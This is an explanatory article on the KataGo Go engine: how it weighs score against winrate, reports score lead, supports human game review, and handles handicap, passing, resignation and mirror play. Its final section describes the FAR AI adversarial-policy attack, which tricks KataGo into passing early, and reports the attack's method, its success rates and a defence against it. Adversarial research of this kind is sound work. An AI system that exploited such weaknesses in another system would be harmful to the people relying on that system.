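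Wu also wanted the policy to learn from positions in which the winner is already clear. The policy learns from the share of visits each move receives in a search, and when every move wins, that share is a poor guide to the best move. The move that gains the most points would probably also be good in a closer game, so rewarding points keeps these positions useful for training. This matters more for KataGo than it did for AlphaGo Zero or Leela Zero, because KataGo doesn't resign its training games and plays many moves after the result is clear.

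The last reason Wu gave in the draft was that people often find it valuable to study "the sharpest lines of play" even when the engine considers the game over.

Wu tested his training reasons for the score utility by removing it from one training run. As he had expected, the policy's training data became less decisive, but the effect on the ownership map was less clear. The network also learned more slowly. In the message announcing KataGo, Wu described the benefit of the score utility as contrary to the intuition programmers had taken from earlier Monte Carlo programs.

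The later version of the paper presents the score utility mainly as a feature for users. In Appendix F, Wu says that its purpose is to improve human game analysis and handicap play. Wu makes the training argument only in a remark in another appendix, that score can give a good signal in positions that are already won or lost. None of the later experiments removes only the score utility, so the evidence that it speeds up training comes from the earlier draft, whose test networks were smaller and weaker than the final ones.

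Handicap play was new in the later version. With a five-stone handicap, KataGo as White would start about 60 points behind, and a move that regained 5 of them would have a score utility of about 0.07, even if the winrate didn't change. *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, says that AlphaZero-style programs "lose any idea of how to play" when they are far behind. It credits the score utility for KataGo's popularity in handicap games.

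That explanation is plausible, but other features probably helped too. KataGo's training included handicap games and a wide range of komi values, so its network was trained on lopsided positions that were missing from Leela Zero's training.

### Does the engine risk won games for points?

One objection is that an engine that values points may gamble with a game it has already won, and KataGo's formula does allow this. Suppose KataGo is 20 points ahead, with c at 0.4. A quiet move wins by 20 points 99% of the time. An attack wins by 60 points if it succeeds and loses by 20 if it fails. The formula scores the attack higher if its chance of success is above about 88%. At that threshold, attacking would lose about eleven more games in a hundred but win the rest by an extra 40 points. With the current default weights, the threshold is a little over 90%.

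KataGo limits the value of points, which rules out the wildest gambles. In the earlier choice between attacking and defending, if KataGo's predicted lead were 2.5 points, its formula would give the defence a total of about 0.80 and the attack about −0.34.

In close games, winrate also matters much more than points. The engine estimates for two handicap stones, quoted earlier, gave Black an 18.4-point lead and a 98.2% winrate. If SAI's curve fits those figures, gaining one point in an even game raises winrate by about 5 percentage points, while the score utility adds the equivalent of only about 0.7 percentage points. The two effects become equal at a lead of about 16 points, and beyond that the score utility has more influence. These figures apply to the opening. In the endgame, the balance shifts at a smaller lead, because even a small lead can be safe. KataGo has no threshold like SAI's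 but gets a similar effect, because points have the most influence when the result is no longer in much doubt.

People on the Computer-go mailing list disagreed about the score utility when Wu announced KataGo. One participant expected it to encourage aggressive and dangerous play. Brian, replying to Wu, called the approach "risk-averse" because its purpose is to keep the points a player already has. The formula partly supports both views. It discounts uncertain gains, as Brian suggested, but it can still favor a move that risks losing the game if the expected gain is large enough.

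The most direct evidence of the danger is SAI's losses to equal opponents and the threshold that removed most of them. SAI's method differs from KataGo's and the tests used a small board, so the exact figures don't apply to KataGo.

As argued earlier, a larger lead protects the engine against its own errors. That is a good reason to make small trades, such as giving up half a percentage point of estimated winrate to keep 8 points. It is a much weaker reason to play the attack that lowers the winrate from 99% to 88%, because an error of 11 percentage points is less likely than an error of half a point, and the attack gives the engine more chances to misjudge the position.

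Wu gave points less weight as the network became stronger. In the training run described in the March 2019 draft, he lowered the weight, c, from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.3. He used 0.25 in the matches that measured KataGo's strength against Leela Zero. The current defaults for the two score weights add up to 0.40, but users can change them. Setting both to zero makes winning the search's only objective, although the network will still suggest moves it learned from games in which points counted.

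## Telling users the score instead of the odds

KataGo uses its score predictions in its search, and a review program can also show them to someone going over a finished game, beside the winrate or in place of it. Reviewers who used Leela Zero had only the winrate, so forum discussions of amateur games were about moves that lowered it by "5%" or "20%".

An engine's win percentages are of little use to most amateurs because they assume both sides play at the engine's level. An engine would rarely lose a 15-point lead, but an 8-kyu player can lose that much to another 8-kyu in one fight and win it back in the next, so either player could still win when the engine gives one side a 96% chance.

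### One mistake, several winrates

SAI's curve, which turns a lead into a winrate, gives an idea of the distortion. With a steepness of 0.22 for the opening, which fits the two-stone handicap figures quoted earlier, and 10 for the end of the game, a review based on winrates would rate four mistakes like this:

| Position before the mistake | Points lost | Winrate before | Winrate after | Drop in percentage points |
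|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, even game | 6 | 50% | 21% | 29 |
| Opening, 30 points behind | 6 | 0.15% | 0.04% | 0.1 |
| Opening, 30 points ahead | 6 | 99.85% | 99.46% | 0.4 |
| End of the game, half a point ahead | 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 98.7 |

The 6-point mistake looks alarming in the even game and almost disappears in the other two. The 1-point slip at the end looks worst of all because it decided the game. But a learner who studies only the biggest drops in winning odds will work on that slip and skip the larger mistakes that made the game close.

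Handicap games show this most clearly. In *Ai reviews for kyus (things the AI taught me)*, a user of the Online Go Server (OGS) explains that each of Black's mistakes may lower Black's winrate by 0 or 0.1 percentage points until one lowers it by 90 or more. The score graph can show the same game as a series of mistakes that lose 1 to 10 points each and together use up Black's advantage.

Some reviewers tried to fix the winrate's problems instead of switching to the score. A player with a 10% winrate may still have good chances in an amateur game, but no move can lower that winrate by 15 percentage points, so a fixed threshold of 15 would never flag the player's mistakes. In *Make me a profile! (Rate my opening, middle, endgame)*, the forum user xela proposed a ratio test, which would count a move as good if it kept at least 70% of the winrate of Leela Zero's preferred move. This would catch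 the 6-point mistake by the player who is 30 points behind, whose winrate falls to about a quarter of what it was. It would miss the same mistake by the player who is 30 points ahead, who keeps 99.6% of their winrate. Black starts most handicap games far ahead like this, so the ratio test fails in the games where the problem is worst.

KataGo's developers designed it to estimate territory and score as well as winrate, which its README says is for "helping analyze kyu and amateur dan games". According to the README, winrate alone picks out only the moves that would change the result at professional or superhuman level.

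The engine also has to judge positions that strong players would never reach, so Wu added such positions to KataGo's training. In 5% of games, the program left the normal opening early by picking three to ten random moves, evaluating each one once, and playing the best. It then adjusted the komi to make the game fair and played on. In 2.5% of positions, it tried an alternative move and searched for the best reply, so that the network would learn to refute moves it might not play. Wu expected these additions to have little effect on strength, but wrote that they made KataGo "more effective as a tool for human amateur game analysis."

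### Reading the ownership map and the score distribution

KataGo's ownership map gives each point on the board a number from −1 to 1. When the numbers are given from Black's perspective, 1 means Black will certainly own the point at the end of the game, and −1 means White will. A value of 0.6 means Black gets the point in about 80% of games. If a white stone is on a point with a value close to 1, KataGo predicts that the stone will die.

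Values near the middle need more care, because points in the same group tend to change hands together. Suppose a black group and its territory cover 20 points in a corner, and each point has a value of 0.5. This usually means that the group lives in three games out of four, giving Black all 20 points, and dies in the fourth, giving them all to White. Under area scoring, the sum of the map's values is the expected margin before komi. The corner adds 10 points to that sum, but in the actual game it will usually be worth 20 points to one player or the other.

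The score distribution shows such a split. KataGo's network assigns a probability to each of 842 possible final margins on a full-sized board, from a loss by 420.5 points to a win by 420.5. In the corner example, the distribution would have two humps about 40 points apart, with the taller one on Black's side.

It also has regular gaps. Nearly every point belongs to one player at the end, so an extra point for Black is usually one fewer for White, and the margin changes in steps of two. With a komi of 7.5, Black can win by 1.5 or 3.5 points but rarely by 2.5. Wu gave the network information about these steps, mostly for appearance.

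Two penalties in training shape the distribution. The first depends only on the probability that the network gave to the exact final margin. The second compares running totals of probability, so it is larger when the prediction is further off. If Black wins by 5.5 points, the second penalty before weighting is 2 if the network put all its probability on a 7.5-point win for Black, and 34 if it put all its probability on a 39.5-point win.

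Programs that use KataGo's analysis engine receive the average and spread of the predicted final score. In the sample output in KataGo's documentation, Black has two handicap stones and an 87% winrate. Black's average lead at the end of the game is about 10.5 points, with a standard deviation of 24. A bell curve with those figures would give Black a winrate of only about 67%. The mismatch arises partly because the search makes the reported spread much too large, a problem noted in the documentation. The spread is still useful for judging which of two positions is more uncertain.

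### The "scoreMean" dispute

Early versions of KataGo reported an average score called scoreMean, which players read as a player's lead in points. *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?* (emerus, December 2019), a thread on Life in 19x19, called this "misleading and wrong." The thread began after other players had agreed, based on KataGo's numbers, that professionals are regularly 5 to 10 points apart by move 30. emerus, a strong amateur, guessed that more than half of 10-kyu KataGo users misunderstood the figure.

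The evidence came from a simple test of how many points a player loses by passing in a balanced opening. The pass in effect swaps the players' roles, so the one who passed now needs the compensation that the opponent needed before. The player should therefore lose twice the fair komi, about 14 or 15 points, but KataGo showed a loss of 19 or 20.

Another user, jlt, confirmed the lower figure by changing the komi. Before the pass, KataGo rated the game as almost even with a komi of 7. After the pass, the game needed a komi of −7 to be almost even. jlt suggested measuring every mistake this way, by how much it changed the komi that would make the game even.

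The number was larger because scoreMean predicted the average final margin if KataGo played both sides from that position. A side that is behind takes risks to win, and most of those risks fail, so the average loss is bigger than the deficit that prompted them. According to a user named Yakago, the effect also appeared with komi set to 0, when KataGo predicted that Black would win by 9 points.

Wu, who posts as lightvector, gave a clearer example in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. Suppose a player is choosing between two moves late in the game. The safe move leads to a quiet endgame and a loss by 4 points, give or take 1. The risky move starts complications that occasionally lead to a narrow win but usually to a heavy defeat, and it loses by 20 points on average.

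For instance, the risky move might win by 1 point in one game out of ten and lose the others by about 22. An engine that considers only its chance of winning would choose it. KataGo's score utility discourages the gamble but doesn't always prevent it. With the weight of 0.4 used earlier and the curve centred on the 20-point loss, saving 16 points is worth about 0.18, which is less than the 0.20 that a 10% chance of winning is worth.

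Now suppose that the game was even until this player made an endgame mistake that cost exactly 4 points. The two ways of measuring the score give very different reviews of that mistake:

| What the engine reports | Before the mistake | After the mistake | Apparent size of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final margin | 0 | −20 | 20 points |
| Points needed to make the game even | 0 | −4 | 4 points |

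The first measure penalizes the player for a gamble that KataGo would have taken later. In the opening, the network similarly adjusts its estimate for the rest of the game. Wu thought this explained KataGo's estimate for the pass, which included about 6 extra points that the losing side would probably give up in middlegame fights.

Not everyone in the thread thought that scoreMean misled players. A 5-kyu player called Jujube had never taken it for points that someone could count on the board. Bill Spight pointed out that human estimates are wildly inaccurate before the endgame and that nobody had built a program to count territory at move 30. Even emerus, who objected to calling scoreMean points, considered it useful and better than percentages.

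When xela asked for a realistic example, emerus offered a professional game in which White seemed to have a large lead by move 41. xela checked it with 20,000 playouts, and KataGo put White just over 7 points ahead at move 40, with a 71% winrate. Three other networks also favored White, with winrates between 65% and 76%. If KataGo overestimated this lead by the same proportion as it overestimated the points lost by passing, White was really about 5 points ahead.

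Uberdude, a four-dan player, counted the same position by hand and got 31 points for Black and 27.5 for White, including komi. This count largely left out potential territory, which made up much of White's advantage. Uberdude noted that players may use "points" to mean guaranteed territory, expected territory, or expected territory plus an allowance for influence. A learner who compares KataGo's figure with a count on the board could therefore be comparing two different things.

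### A new output for the lead

Within a day of the first post, Wu offered to train the network to predict the number of points needed to bring the winning chances close to 50%. KataGo now calls this number the score lead. If a player leads by 10 points, taking away 10 points should make the game even. The lead should also change by exactly 1 point when komi changes by 1, which wasn't true of scoreMean.

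Wu expected to lose "several percent of selfplay efficiency" by adding the extra output. xela asked whether this would only slow training, with no real effect on strength. Wu answered that it would affect strength, because after any fixed amount of training the network would be only as strong as one trained for a few percent less time. He accepted that loss to provide a number that mainly helped people reading the analysis.

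In a later post in *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, he explained that the score utility would keep using the old prediction because he worried that replacing it would disrupt the mathematics of adding the two utilities. He also reported that a new test run had underestimated differences in score, where earlier runs had overestimated them. A user who upgraded to a new network might have seen the reported size of an old mistake change for reasons unrelated to the game.

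KataGo introduced the lead in version 1.3, released in January 2020. As an example, the release notes say that older networks might have valued an extra black stone at the start of the game at 20 points, while the new ones valued it at about 14. The notes also describe the new training run as faster than the previous one, so other improvements more than offset the slowdown from the new output.

The first networks had a bug that sometimes made them report a lead of about 70 points when the actual lead was over 100. This mattered for beginners' games and for nine-stone handicaps, where Black starts with a lead that large. Wu corrected the training five days later, but networks already released could still make the error.

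KataGo kept the label scoreMean for compatibility but now uses it for the lead, so existing review programs got the new number without code changes. It reports the old value, the average final margin, separately as scoreSelfplay. In the sample output above, Black's lead is 8.2 points, about 2 points less than that average.

The search can still bring back some of the old behaviour. If KataGo's search has found the risky move and chosen it, the reported lead will include the points that the move gives up. In Wu's example, that could again turn a 4-point deficit into a 20-point one. He expected this only for specific tactics that the search could find, since the network's estimate would no longer allow for gambles far in the future.

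### Showing mistakes in points

KaTrain, a free desktop program that runs KataGo, marks each move with a dot whose colour shows how many points the move lost. The dot's size shows whether the opponent punished the mistake. If a move loses 10 points and the reply gives all 10 back, the dot has the colour of a 10-point mistake but is as small as possible. If the opponent takes full advantage, the dot is large.

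The manual advises weaker players to concentrate on large red or purple dots and leave the smaller mistakes to stronger players. An unpunished mistake is still a mistake, but opponents at a low rank may rarely know how to exploit it. The size of the dot therefore adds some evidence about the players to an evaluation that otherwise assumes strong play.

KaTrain also colours suggested moves by their expected loss and gives a move a small dot when its evaluation is very uncertain. The user can ask for more visits on those moves or switch on the ownership map, which KaTrain calls expected territory. In a teaching game, the program takes back a bad enough move so the player can try again.

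On OGS, users can choose between a winrate display and a score display. *Understanding the AI review* explains that the number on a move is the percentage lost in the winrate display and the points lost in the score display. The site also picks out three moves worth reviewing. It originally chose them by their effect on the winrate, but the user who described the handicap graphs reported a plan to choose them by score instead.

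A newer chart on OGS counts each player's moves by quality, from excellent to blunder, with a separate category for joseki, the standard corner sequences that players memorise. In *Move “Type” chart*, anoek, the site's developer, explains that these moves were filling the "excellent" category without giving players anything to learn. Others objected that choosing a joseki takes judgement, and that a standard sequence can be a blunder if it doesn't suit the rest of the board. One user in *Move “Type” chart* preferred to define every category strictly by points lost against KataGo's choice, arguing that any other criterion would be more confusing.

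According to the same discussion, a review sometimes shows a move gaining points because it compares the score after the move with an estimate made before it. Such a gain shouldn't be possible if the engine had already found the best move, but the earlier search may have given the move few playouts, so the later evaluation can be more accurate and more favourable. Such errors can also make a move look worse than it was, so a half-point loss in a quick review may mean nothing.

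AI Sensei, a website that sells deeper analysis of games, gives advice by rank in its *News*. It tells players from 15 to 10 kyu to look at the three to five biggest point losses in each game, which are usually tactical. It suggests that stronger kyu players ask what was wrong with the strategy behind a 4-point loss. For dan players, 1- or 2-point losses matter when they recur across many games. According to AI Sensei's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a user can press a number key to set the threshold for mistakes and then jump from one mistake to the next.

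In 2026 AI Sensei switched to KataGo's new transformer network, which uses the same kind of architecture as large language models. The site reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often at the same number of playouts. Better evaluation makes the point losses more accurate, but they are still measured against superhuman play.

### What a lead leaves out

A lead of 10 points can rest on settled territory or on an attack that might fail. A winrate can help tell these cases apart, because the same lead gives a higher winrate when the game is nearly settled. During the scoreMean dispute, another forum user, Marcel Grünauer, asked for this reason whether a score estimate should come with a probability. Showing both numbers is better than dropping the winrate.

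Neither the score lead nor the odds of winning predicts what will happen when an amateur plays the position. The lead is the handicap that would balance a game between two strong engines. TelegraphGo, a four-dan player, observed in the scoreMean thread that no engine then available could show how easy a move was for people to handle. Engines complicate games in their own way, and they invade an opponent's area much more readily than most people do.

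Giving users the score instead of the odds can make a sensible choice look like a mistake. Suppose KataGo recommends an invasion that loses nothing if the player finds every follow-up move and 20 points otherwise. A 5-kyu player who would find them 60% of the time loses 8 points on average by invading. A simple defensive move always loses 3. A review will mark the defence as a 3-point mistake, although it leaves this player 5 points better off on average than the recommended move.

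Small losses are the least reliable for the same reason. A contributor to the OGS discussion argued that a 1-point loss means very little below professional level, and that AI review can be counterproductive for people who don't know how to use it. The advice to start with the largest losses partly addresses this problem, because a move that lets 20 stones die is bad at any rank, while a 1-point difference between two openings may depend on fights that neither player could handle.

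Winrates have the same weakness, and points at least give the same size to the 6-point mistakes in the table at the top of this section. To account for the player's level, a review needs information about how people at that level play.

KataGo's documentation suggests ways to compare a player's mistake with what is usual for their rank, using its Human SL network, which predicts the moves of players of a chosen rank. A program could calculate the average and spread of the results of the moves those players are likely to choose. Suppose a 5-kyu player's move loses 6 points. If players of that rank lose 5 points on average in the same position, with a standard deviation of 4, the move was only a quarter of a standard deviation worse than average. If they lose 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1, it was five standard deviations worse and probably deserves attention first.

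Another suggestion is to give more weight to mistakes that a player four ranks higher would be much less likely to make. This would emphasise mistakes the learner might soon be able to avoid, rather than moves that only an engine would reject. The documentation presents both measures as open questions and gives no results from using them.

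## Settings that make an engine a better opponent for people

People who play against KataGo run into problems that don't matter when they use it to review games. The engine may take a long time to move in a game it has already won, spend moves capturing stones that are clearly dead, or start every handicap game with the same corner invasions. Wu has dealt with most of these problems by adding hand-written settings that change how KataGo uses its network but leave the network unchanged.

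Other programs use the Go Text Protocol (GTP), a standard set of commands, to have KataGo play a move or analyse a position. Some settings affect only one of these tasks. The table shows the values in *gtp_example.cfg* as of May 2024. Later release notes, up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list new settings but no changes to these values.

| What the setting does | Name | Value | Affects |
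|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the customary move when several are worth the same | rootEndingBonusPoints | 0.5 points | Both |
| Removes moves that only delay a loss | rootPruneUselessMoves | On | Both |
| Answers a pass with a pass, leaving dead stones on the board | friendlyPassOk | Depends on the rules | Play |
| Never counts on a pass to end the game | conservativePass | On | Both |
| Searches less after one pass, or after two | searchFactorAfterOnePass, searchFactorAfterTwoPass | 50%, 25% | Play |
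| Searches less when far ahead | searchFactorWhenWinning | 40% | Play |
| Resigns after several hopeless turns | resignThreshold, resignConsecTurns | −0.90, 3 turns | Play |
| Refuses to resign when the score is close | resignMinScoreDifference | Off | Play |
| Avoids repeating a corner pattern | avoidRepeatedPatternUtility | 0.005 in handicap games, otherwise 0 | Play |
| Counters an opponent who copies its moves | antiMirror | On in play, off in analysis | Play |
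| Assumes a difference in strength in handicap games | dynamicPlayoutDoublingAdvantageCapPerOppLead | 0.045 | Play |
| Assumes a fixed difference in strength | playoutDoublingAdvantage | 0 | Both |

### Ending the game

Late in a game, many moves lead to the same final score, so an engine that optimizes only for wins and points won't necessarily choose the one a person would play. The ending bonus breaks these ties. The configuration file describes it as a slight incentive to "behave human-like" when passing, filling neutral points and staying out of its own territory. Wu's 2019 paper presents this kind of bias as a way to shorten training games, which saves computing time. Prompt passing also makes games less tedious for human opponents.

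Suppose KataGo is Black and leads by 3.5 points under area scoring. Every border is closed and no neutral points are left. If the bonus works as a half-point penalty on moves that people would find pointless, KataGo's options look like this:

| Black's move | Final margin | Margin after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Fill a point inside Black's own territory | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Put a hopeless stone inside White's territory | 3.5 | 3.0 |

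Neither of the last two moves changes the score, so without the penalty KataGo might play either of them. The penalty makes it pass instead, as a person would.

The penalty is small, because half a point near the centre of the score utility's curve is worth about 0.007, or a third of a percentage point of winrate. A move that gains a whole point is worth about twice as much, so KataGo will still play it.

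Under territory scoring, neither filling a neutral point nor passing changes the score. People usually fill the neutral points before they stop, and the bonus favours doing so. Under area scoring, KataGo doesn't need the bonus to fill them, because each neutral point is worth a point to the player who fills it.

A losing engine can drag out a game by making threats that its opponent has to answer. These moves may lose no points under area scoring, and the game continues until they run out. KataGo removes these moves from its search by default.

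Friendly passing lets KataGo leave dead stones on the board, as people do. KataGo's *Distributed Client Bugfixes, Friendly Passing, Engine Bugfixes* explains that under named rules such as Japanese, KataGo more often answers a pass with a pass if no move would gain anything. When a program asks for the final score under these rules, KataGo estimates it with the dead stones removed. Friendly passing is off under Tromp-Taylor rules, the default in the example file, so a user who wants it has to choose different rules. A user who sets each rule individually has to turn it on.

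The conservative-pass setting prevents the opposite error. Suppose KataGo is Black, and White passes before capturing a few dead black stones. Under Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo might be able to pass and win on a technicality. On a server where players remove dead stones before counting, the same pass would lose. With the setting on, KataGo doesn't assume its own pass will end the game, and it keeps looking for a real gain.

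A related setting applies only to territory scoring. Under those rules, KataGo's training games continue after the passes into the cleanup phases described earlier. These phases would confuse most people, and by default KataGo prevents games played through GTP from reaching them.

### Pace and resignation

The example file limits KataGo to 500 visits per move. The limit drops to half (250) after one pass and a quarter (125) after two. When KataGo is winning by a wide margin, it may use as few as 200. According to the file, these reductions are for "human-friendliness" and should be turned off in a controlled match against another program, where each side should get a fixed amount of computation per move.

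An engine can also reply too quickly for a person's comfort. On a fast computer, KataGo may answer a move as soon as the person has played it. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the notes for version 1.15.0 from July 2024, introduced two settings for a random delay before each move, delayMoveScale and delayMoveMax. The delay is shorter on average when the move is obvious, which roughly imitates how a person recaptures a stone almost at once but takes longer to choose between two corners. The engine does no extra search during the delay, so its moves stay the same.

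KataGo resigns when its estimate of the result stays below −0.90 for three of its turns in a row. On this scale, −1 is a certain loss and +1 a certain win, so −0.90 corresponds to a 5% winrate. Requiring three turns keeps a single bad estimate from ending the game.

A 5% threshold works badly at the start of a handicap game. In the engine estimates quoted earlier, White has only a 1.8% winrate against two handicap stones before making a move. A program that followed only the threshold could resign after three turns, even though a stronger player would normally expect to win the game. The release notes collected in KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* mention logic that guards against resigning too early. Version 1.15.0 added a setting, resignMinMovesPerBoardArea, that requires a minimum number of moves before resignation, in proportion to the board's area. With a value of 0.25, for example,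 KataGo couldn't resign in about the first 90 moves of a full-sized game.

By default, KataGo resigns when it evaluates a game as certainly lost, even if the margin is only a point and a half. Many amateurs would rather finish the game and count, and an amateur opponent might still make a two-point mistake that reverses the result. If the user sets the minimum score difference to 10, KataGo plays on whenever it estimates that it is behind by 10 points or less. This seems sensible for teaching games, since a beginner who is about to win by 3 points still has to play the endgame correctly.

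### Variety

KataGo chooses its moves partly at random. Early in the game, the chance of playing a move is roughly proportional to the square of its visits, so if two moves have 300 and 150 visits, KataGo plays the second about 20% of the time. The randomness fades as the game goes on. The later setting uses the tenth power instead of the square, which gives the same second move about one chance in a thousand. This gives KataGo some variety in the opening, when several moves are often about equally good, and very little in later fights, where the second choice may be a blunder.

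Even with random choice, an engine can play the same sequence in all four corners. Wu, writing as lightvector (2021), announced in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that KataGo could now avoid playing the same joseki in more than one corner. In handicap games, each matching move carries a default penalty of 0.005, equivalent to a quarter of a percentage point of winrate or about 0.4 points on the board, so KataGo will still repeat the pattern if the alternative is clearly worse. In even games, the penalty is zero.

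A regular opponent may also see the same opening in game after game. If the user supplies a folder, KataGo can save its moves there and avoid them in later games. The suggested penalty is 0.004 per matching move, and older moves gradually count for less. If KataGo saves the first 50 moves of each game, the saved record is equivalent to about 40 games, so a move played in every game would have a penalty of around 0.16, or 8 percentage points of winrate. KataGo would normally switch to another move long before then, but according to the file, even 0.004 is fairly large and may cause some strange early moves. Its advice is to ignore the first few moves, so that KataGo doesn't start avoiding ordinary corner openings.

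Users can instead supply their own game records and tell KataGo to avoid the patterns in them, or to favour those patterns by making the penalty negative. They can limit this to one named player's moves. A club player preparing for a particular opponent could use this setting to meet that opponent's openings more often. But it only adds a small preference to KataGo's usual judgement, so it doesn't make KataGo play at the opponent's level.

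Version 1.9.0 also made KataGo, when it plays Black, open in the upper right corner, as Go etiquette prefers. The four corners of an empty board are equivalent by symmetry, so the change doesn't make KataGo weaker.

### Mirror Go

Some people try to beat engines by playing mirror Go, which means copying every move on the opposite side of the board. If White can keep the position symmetrical to the end, White will usually win by komi. Black can break the symmetry by taking the centre point, which has no opposite point, but one stone there is rarely enough to make up for komi. Black needs a fight that reaches the centre, so that the centre stone decides the fight.

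The player who started the forum thread *Mirror Go as white* found that KataGo, playing Black, kept the game even for a long time while building a capturing race worth about 100 points, then took the centre and won the race. The same player thought a person would find this plan very hard to carry out, because Black has to play every move accurately while setting it up.

Wu replied that KataGo has special logic for mirror Go. It makes the engine slightly favour plans of this kind, and favour them more strongly in difficult cases, such as when Black is copying and also receives the komi. The logic is off by default in analysis because it biases the reported winrates. Some programs use KataGo to analyse a position and then play its top choice, so their users may get a weaker response to mirror Go.

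### Playing as the stronger side in a handicap game

In a handicap game, White has to rely on the weaker player's mistakes, but an engine normally doesn't allow for them. KataGo's playoutDoublingAdvantage setting makes the network evaluate positions as if the players were unequal.

KataGo learns in training to adjust its play when one side is stronger than the other. Wu, posting as lightvector in *KataGo new run*, explained that in a small share of training games, one side searches more than the other but starts at a disadvantage in handicap stones or komi. The network receives an extra input that identifies the stronger side. Over many games, it learns that this side does better than expected from the position alone, especially when the position is messy. Its policy becomes more aggressive for the stronger side and favours solid moves that keep the game simple for the weaker side.

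Both sides try to play well in these games, but the weaker side makes mistakes because it searches less. It also learns to defend against the stronger side's complications. When a person later uses the setting, KataGo searches the normal number of positions for both colours. Only the network's input changes, identifying the player to move as the stronger one on White's turns and the weaker one on Black's. The network's policy, winrate and score predictions change accordingly.

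Earlier versions of KataGo often began high-handicap games by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, which lie on the third line from both edges. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games but still tended to play at the 3-3 point in even games. Wu guessed that the invasions settled the corners too quickly and made the game too easy for a weaker opponent. KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation* announced the feature for general use.

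The setting counts doublings of search effort. At 1, KataGo plays as if it searches twice as much as its opponent, and at 3, the maximum, eight times as much. At negative values, it plays as if it were the weaker side. The default version adjusts to the handicap and caps the assumed advantage at 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead. When Black has two handicap stones and leads by 18.4 points, White's cap is 0.8 doublings, or about 1.8 times Black's search. With four stones and a lead of 47.3 points, the cap is 2.1 doublings, or about 4.4 times.

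According to the configuration file, the automatic version greatly improves KataGo's strength in handicap games. On the forum, Wu posted a seven-stone game that KataGo had won against an amateur on OGS. A one-dan player, iopq, admired how Black slowly lost points without any horrible blunders. Another user, sorin, pointed out that two of Black's moves were blunders but still thought the new style worked "amazingly well." One or two games can show a change of style, but not how many extra handicap stones KataGo could give.

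The training opponents were also much stronger than most people. Wu said that even with little search, KataGo was better than a high-dan amateur. The setting therefore prepares White to outplay a strong but slightly less thorough opponent, and White won't necessarily choose the complications that would trouble a 10-kyu player.

### Why analysis leaves out the handicap setting

Someone reviewing a handicap game usually wants to know how far ahead Black was and which moves reduced the lead. If the network is set to treat White as stronger, its score estimate subtracts the points Black is predicted to lose later, so an 18-point lead might appear as 12. The reviewer couldn't tell how much of that estimate came from the position and how much from the assumption about the players. KataGo therefore applies this setting automatically only when it chooses moves to play.

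Dontbtme asked in *KataGo new run* which version to use for reviewing handicap games. lightvector guessed that a player could learn from the new version's moves for Black how to protect a large lead against someone who reads and fights better, perhaps by giving up a few points to avoid a sharp fight. The ordinary version would suggest the best moves against an equal opponent. Dontbtme decided to stay with the ordinary version because its score would be fairer.

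Both kinds of advice can be useful. Users can get the first by setting a fixed value, which also affects analysis. Wu suggested that someone reviewing a game they had played as White might try an aggressive setting. The reported scores and winrates will then include the assumed difference in strength.

KataGo also handles recent moves differently in play and in analysis. Its network normally takes them into account, and this is the default in play. In analysis, KataGo is designed to limit their influence, because a strange sequence can distort the network's predictions. This helps amateurs review their games, which are more likely than KataGo's own to contain strange sequences.

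### Did human-like passing make KataGo lose?

The most serious objection to these settings is that an engine taught to end games politely might pass when it shouldn't. Researchers appeared to have found an example in 2022, when they trained a program, called an adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played so badly that human amateurs could beat it, but it won by getting KataGo to pass too early.

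FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a trick in which an adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters some weak stones there. KataGo correctly judges that it could capture most of them, but it passes before doing so. The adversary passes too, and the game ends with the weak stones still on the board.

In a hypothetical game of this kind, the adversary's corner covers 90 points, including its stones there. The adversary has another 35 stones scattered through KataGo's area, and KataGo has 75 stones. The remaining 161 points are empty and connect to both colours.

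| Scoring | Adversary | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| People remove the 35 dead stones | 90 | 271 |
| Tromp-Taylor, with every stone alive | 125 | 75 |

People would score the game as an enormous win for KataGo, but the computer rules give it to the adversary. Some readers concluded that KataGo was playing by human rules and had lost on a technicality. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* suggested that KataGo's developers had built it for the way people play Go. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear than it had first seemed.

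Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) answered in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that they had turned off KataGo's human-like options, including friendly passing. They ran most of the games with KataGo's built-in match tool, which doesn't support those options. For the rest, played through GTP, they set the same computer rules and disabled the options themselves. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it was configured to use.

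Wang and colleagues also checked whether KataGo had trained under the rules used in the test, a slightly modified form of Tromp-Taylor. KataGo trains under many combinations of rules, and its network receives the current combination as an input. The test's rules were at least as common in training as any other combination. Wu told them privately that these rules accounted for "a few %" of the training data, or as much as 10% to 20% counting variants whose differences didn't matter for the test. They report that he also confirmed the weakness independently.

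This is strong evidence against blaming the settings, but it doesn't fully explain why the network favored passing. In training games with territory scoring, a player can correctly pass with dead stones still on the board, because the cleanup phases come later. The network might have kept some of that habit under rules where it was wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that the network should learn to adapt because it receives the rules as an input, but the attack suggests that it hadn't learned this perfectly.

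The attack worked best against KataGo without search, which was about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary won 99.9% of those games. Against KataGo with 8 visits per move, it won 88% when it could simulate KataGo's search exactly and 15% when it used a simulation that took less computation. FAR AI puts the limit of the attack at about 8 visits. An earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported a win rate of more than 80% against KataGo with nearly superhuman amounts of search, so the later results make the weakness look much narrower.

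Search helps because KataGo can score a finished game exactly under the rules instead of estimating its value. When it examines its own pass followed by the opponent's pass, it finds that the supposed win is a loss. A person using the example file's 500 visits would be very unlikely to see the problem.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simple defence. They stopped KataGo from passing until its only legal moves were inside territory that would stay safe however many moves in a row the opponent made. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, and KataGo's playing strength hardly changed. The defence would annoy a human opponent, since KataGo would have to keep filling the board long after both players knew the result.

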